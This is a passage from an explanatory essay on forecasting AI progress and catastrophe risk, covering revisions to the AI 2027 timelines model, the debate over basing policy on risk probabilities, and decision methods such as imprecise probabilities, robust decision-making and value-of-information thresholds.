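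The model also treated the 15-minute starting point as exact, although METR had published error bars for it. The people whose working times METR used were not leading experts and didn't know the tasks beforehand, so a comparison with experts would have given shorter horizons. But measuring the starting point more precisely would not have helped much. If doublings always take 4.5 months, an error of a factor of two in the starting horizon moves the forecast by 4.5 months. The growth rate matters far more, and METR's data gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025 but 3.5 months for 2024–2025 alone. Using the seven-month rate for the whole period gives a forecast of 114 months, while using the 3.5-month rate gives 57 months.

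### The authors' reply and revisions

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticisms but accepts some. A mistake in the code had made the forecast date for a superhuman coder about nine months too early. The project addressed all the faults that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few small improvements of its own. These changes moved Lifland's median for this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

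The forecasters still defend a curve that grows faster than an exponential, and now think they should have given such curves more weight. Their reason is that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which no exponential curve reaches in a finite time. This is a reasonable argument that growth must speed up at some point if AI ever becomes that capable. But many curves speed up, and the argument doesn't establish whether each doubling should take 5%, 10% or 15% less time than the last, or when the acceleration should begin.

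They also argue that large corrections are normal in such a young field. For example, fixing an error in an earlier model of AI progress by Tom Davidson moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030. If they are right, a median such as "August 2027" can be trusted only to within several years at best, even though it names a month.

Fixing the mistake in the code made the faster-than-exponential curve match the past growth of the time horizon much better, but made the exponential curve match it worse. The forecasters call the good match luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publishing. The match is also a weak test of the forecast, because curves that are similar over the past few years can differ enormously over the next few.

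### How the scenario's first predictions turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grade their own scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimate that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judge that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. On this measure, a milestone that was due after 12 months but took 18 counts as about 67% of the predicted pace.

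OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, though this was predicted to happen by June. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than predicted, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that computing would not dominate, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason is sensible, but they chose the method while grading their own work.

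One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the low grade for how much AI speeds up research mostly reflects a downward revision of the starting estimate, not slow growth since then. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR's first trial had not yet come out. If someone expects a rise from 1.2 to 1.4 and later learns that the true figures were 1.0 and 1.2, the growth was as expected, but progress measured from the original starting point looks like zero.

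The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which prediction the same measurements are compared with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But it was only 0.66 times as fast as in the originally published graph, which contained an error and showed a faster rise.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would shift the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. When they published the grades, Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated programming was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s. They doubted that even the 2026 results would let anyone be highly confident about whether the jump would begin in 2027.

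## Whether to state one number, a range or something else

When the AI Futures Project corrected its timeline model, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved by more than two years. Forecasters disagree about how to report an estimate that can change this much. Some would state one number, some would state a range or several numbers, and others think governments shouldn't rely on such estimates at all.

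### Keeping the probabilities out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with past cases, a theory, or a record of good forecasts. They think all three fail for AI catastrophe.

Car insurers have the accident records of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which records they use. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

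A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause one. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the unknowns concern technology and government.

That leaves the forecaster's record, but exaggerating the probabilities of rare events barely changes a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always states the true probability. The other does too, except when it is below 1%, and then states 1%. It would take about a hundred million questions for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier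 score.

The numbers are this large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If all the events had true chances below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. It is therefore possible in principle to identify someone who exaggerates small risks. But nobody has 1,000 questions with known outcomes about events that resemble an AI takeover, so the objection still holds for forecasts of such events.

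People can easily exaggerate in this way. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because a lower figure would sound overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such forecasts because a government that limits people's freedom, for instance by restricting the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine. They want governments to choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to the forecasts as research, or in principle to probabilities for one-off events, which Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends.

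Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who make decisions are forecasting anyway. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, points out that "negligible" is itself a vague forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk is also a vague forecast.

Numbers also make it easier to compare two people's views. In Hickman's example, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of a catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

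The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk alone contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's present estimate. This mistake in the example helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

Forecasters can also revise a number as news comes in. On Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. On 9 February, Al Jazeera had published an article saying that Russia would not invade.

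Hickman's reply shows that stated probabilities are useful for finding disagreements and tracking changes of mind. It doesn't show that a 10% estimate of AI catastrophe is accurate. Unlike the question of AI catastrophe, the Ukraine question had an answer within months. But doubts about estimating the risk apply in both directions, as one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay commented. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and a sensible policy also has to work reasonably well if the risk is high.

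### An exact number and its resilience

Some forecasters would keep the exact number, however uncertain they are, and separately state its resilience, meaning how little they expect it to change with more evidence or thought. For example, someone might give a 50% chance that a coin will land heads and a 50% chance that it is morning in a town they have never heard of. The coin estimate is resilient, but a quick search would move the other estimate almost to 0% or 100%.

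They argue against rounding because it discards information, and the loss can affect later steps of a calculation. Suppose a charity's analyst thinks there is a 12% chance of a famine that would kill 100,000 people. A $10 million programme would save a quarter of them.

| Chance of famine | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3,000 | $3,300 |
| 10% | 2,500 | $4,000 |

Rounding 12% to 10% reduces the expected benefit by a sixth. If the charity funds only programmes that cost less than $3,500 per life, it would reject this one because of the rounding alone.

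If the analyst thinks five more hours of work would probably move the 12% estimate by six points, the charity should pay for those hours, because the decision is too sensitive to rest on a rough guess. The cost per life would be $6,700 at 6% and $2,200 at 18%. If the charity has to decide today, 12% is still a better basis than 10%, because it is the analyst's best guess.

If events an analyst calls 12% likely happen no more often than those she calls 10% likely, the extra precision adds no information. This would happen if she believed 10% but wrote 12% to look careful.

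A statement of resilience has to be consistent with the estimate it accompanies. A forecaster who says 12% can expect to revise that to 6% or 18% with equal probability, since these average 12%. A forecaster who thinks revisions to 6% and 30% are equally likely should already be saying 18%. A low estimate also limits how far a forecaster can expect to revise it. Someone who says 1% can expect at most a 5% chance of later saying 20%, because 5% of 20% is already 1%.

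Forecasters can check how resilient their estimates are by recording how much they expected to change them and how much they did. But a resilient estimate can still be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, neither side moved much, so both estimates were fairly resilient, though at least one must be far from the truth. A reader who sees only "20%, and I don't expect to change my mind" can't tell whether the forecaster has good evidence or is just stubborn.

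### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, who used the half-seen die to separate chance from ignorance, would ask experts about the evidence on each side. The expert divides a total of one into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

Certainty that a claim is true and certainty that it is false need not add up to one. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a colonel of murder, a jury has 80% Belief in the colonel's guilt. The other 20% does not count towards his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation is not evidence either way.

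Two experts can give the same probability for very different reasons, and two others can share the same Belief while their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. The table uses Lohn's numbers:

| Expert | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Cara | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
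| Dev | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

Suppose Ana and Ben both put the risk of a catastrophe at one in four. Ana knows everything relevant, while Ben knows almost nothing and bases his estimate on the little evidence he has. A policymaker might commission research after hearing Ben's estimate but not after hearing Ana's, because Ana has nothing left to learn.

Cara's and Dev's probabilities are the ones that the sceptical and concerned groups gave at the start of the 2023 debate. If the groups reasoned as Cara and Dev do, they would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. Nobody asked the groups for the other numbers, so we don't know whether they reasoned this way.

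The formula for the probability can give strange results. An expert with 15% certainty of catastrophe, no certainty against it and 85% ignorance gets 0.15 / (0.15 + 0), or 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 57.5%, so the result depends heavily on how ignorance is treated, which the evidence can't settle.

Combining experts' judgements raises similar problems. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and their evidence is independent. An analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or belief that no catastrophe will occur. If they represent belief, the conflict between the experts is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Yager's rule treats this 0.29 as ignorance, whereas Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest.

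| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Lohn calls these varied and sometimes strange results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that they may be less accurate because analysts have had less practice with them. He defends them mainly as a way to think and communicate more clearly.

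His practical advice is to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask them separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and against it. That seems worth doing even if one never uses the combination rules.

### Sets of probabilities

Another way to represent ignorance is to use many probabilities at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this to a committee in which each member has a precise view. The committee's range runs from its members' lowest probability to their highest.

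The standard example is an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. They would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of odds justifies both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. With a range, the chance of red is exactly 1/3 and the chance of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so a person who dislikes unknown odds can consistently make both choices. (Another explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging it.)

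In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues against the statistician Peter Walley's view that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence. Chandler, who discusses Elga's argument, says that models like Walley's have become influential in fields from statistics to engineering.

The main difficulty with a wide range is that it can leave a choice undecided. Suppose a failure would cost a company $1 billion, and the company knows only that the probability is between 1% and 30%. It can buy a full safeguard for $100 million, which prevents the whole loss, or a partial one for $60 million, which prevents half. The table gives the total expected cost in millions of dollars.

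| Option | If the probability is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| Partial safeguard | 65 | 110 | 210 |
| Full safeguard | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. That excludes the partial safeguard, which is never best. Walley's more permissive rule excludes an option only if the same alternative beats it at every probability. It allows the partial safeguard, which beats the full one at 1% and beats having none at 30%. Neither rule settles whether the company should buy the full safeguard.

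Being undecided also differs from being indifferent. If the price of one of two options falls by a dollar, a manager who was indifferent between them will choose the cheaper one, but a manager who was undecided may remain so.

Elga's criticism concerns bets offered one after another. Suppose a person puts the chance of an event between 20% and 80%. The first bet wins $150 if the event happens and loses $100 if it doesn't. The second loses $100 if the event happens and wins $150 if it doesn't. The first is favourable only if the chance is above 40%, and the second only if it is below 60%, so the person might refuse each in turn, even though taking both guarantees a profit of $50. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one.

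A defender can answer that someone who knows both bets are coming should judge them together and take both. This works for the bets but doesn't help the company, which has only one decision to make. In a thesis that defends sets of probabilities, Bradley concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are "inevitably difficult". Choosing a single number would make the decision easier, but the company wouldn't know any more about the risk.

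### Robust decision-making

Policy researchers at RAND have tried to avoid this difficulty by starting from the options instead of the forecast. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes using computers to test strategies against very many possible futures. The analyst looks for the conditions in which each strategy does badly, and for strategies that do tolerably well in most futures.

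One way to compare strategies is by regret, the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in the same future. The company's maximum regret is $200 million without a safeguard, $110 million with the partial safeguard and $90 million with the full safeguard. The maximum occurs at a probability of 30% for the first two options and 1% for the third. A manager who wants to minimize the maximum regret would buy the full safeguard without deciding how likely each probability is.

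However, the answer depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the highest probability were 15% instead of 30%, the worst regret without a safeguard would fall to $50 million, and going without one would become the best choice. Deciding whether to include 30% therefore requires a judgement about likelihood, even though the rule itself contains no probabilities.

Adaptable plans reduce this problem. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of scenarios for AI and designing policies that can change as events unfold. The company might buy the partial safeguard now and agree to buy the rest if a chosen warning sign appears. Such a plan helps only if the sign appears early enough, which is doubtful for some AI catastrophes.

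Lempert (2025) says in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the aim is better decisions, not better predictions, and that searching for predictions can be counterproductive. That is convincing when people can find a policy that works across the whole range of outcomes, but otherwise they still need to know more about how likely those outcomes are.

### When more precision changes a decision

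Suppose a safeguard costs C and wholly prevents a loss L. If the probability of the loss is p, the expected loss without the safeguard is pL. The safeguard is therefore worth buying when pL is greater than C, or when

p > C/L

The threshold probability for buying the company's full safeguard is $100 million / $1 billion = 10%. If the company knows that the probability lies between 12% and 30%, it should buy. Narrowing the range to 19–21% wouldn't change that decision, so the extra precision wouldn't help. Narrowing a range of 1% to 8% wouldn't help either, because the company shouldn't buy at any probability in that range.

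Rounding is harmless in the same cases, but it matters when the threshold lies between the exact number and the rounded one. If the safeguard cost $110 million, the threshold would be 11%, and a forecaster who rounded 12% to 10% would lead the company to reject a safeguard worth buying. The expected cost of that mistake is $120 million − $110 million = $10 million.

More analysis can be valuable when the range straddles the threshold. Suppose the probability is either 4% or 12%, and the company thinks these equally likely. The average is 8%, so without further study the company should not buy the $100 million safeguard and should accept an expected loss of $80 million. A study that could show for certain which figure is right would have a 50% chance of showing that it is 12%. The company would then buy the safeguard and reduce its expected cost from $120 million to $100 million. The study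 is therefore worth 0.5 × $20 million = $10 million.

Real studies can be wrong. The table shows what the company should pay for a study that identifies the right figure only some of the time, and is equally likely to do so whichever figure is right.

| How often the study is right | Probability of loss after it reports 12% | Best decision after that report | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
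| 100% | 12% | Buy | $10 million |
| 80% | 10.4% | Buy | $2 million |
| 60% | 8.8% | Don't buy | Nothing |

The study that is right 60% of the time would slightly improve the company's expected Brier score. But it can't move the probability above 10%, so the company would do the same thing whatever the result. If an estimate is so resilient that no affordable study could move it across the threshold, the company should stop analysing and act on its best guess.

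When several studies are possible, the most useful is one whose result could change the decision. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), experts on AI risk drew up branching sets of questions to find the ones whose answers would be most informative.

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary so widely that many thresholds fall between them. Based on their final medians of 0.12% and 20%, both groups would favour a fully effective safeguard that costs less than 0.12% of the loss and reject one that costs more than 20%, but they would disagree about any safeguard in between. The policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their threshold is in effect zero, so supporting them doesn't require an estimate of the risk.

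People often disagree about more than the probability. If a safeguard prevents only a share s of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(sL), so halving the safeguard's effectiveness doubles the probability needed to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would increase the risk, which would make s negative. If they are right, no probability of catastrophe would justify the restrictions, and a more precise estimate of p would not settle the argument.

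The size of L can matter even more. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might otherwise have lived, which makes L so large that almost any probability exceeds the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Two people who agree that the risk is exactly 1% can still disagree about a safeguard if one counts only people alive today and the other counts all future generations.
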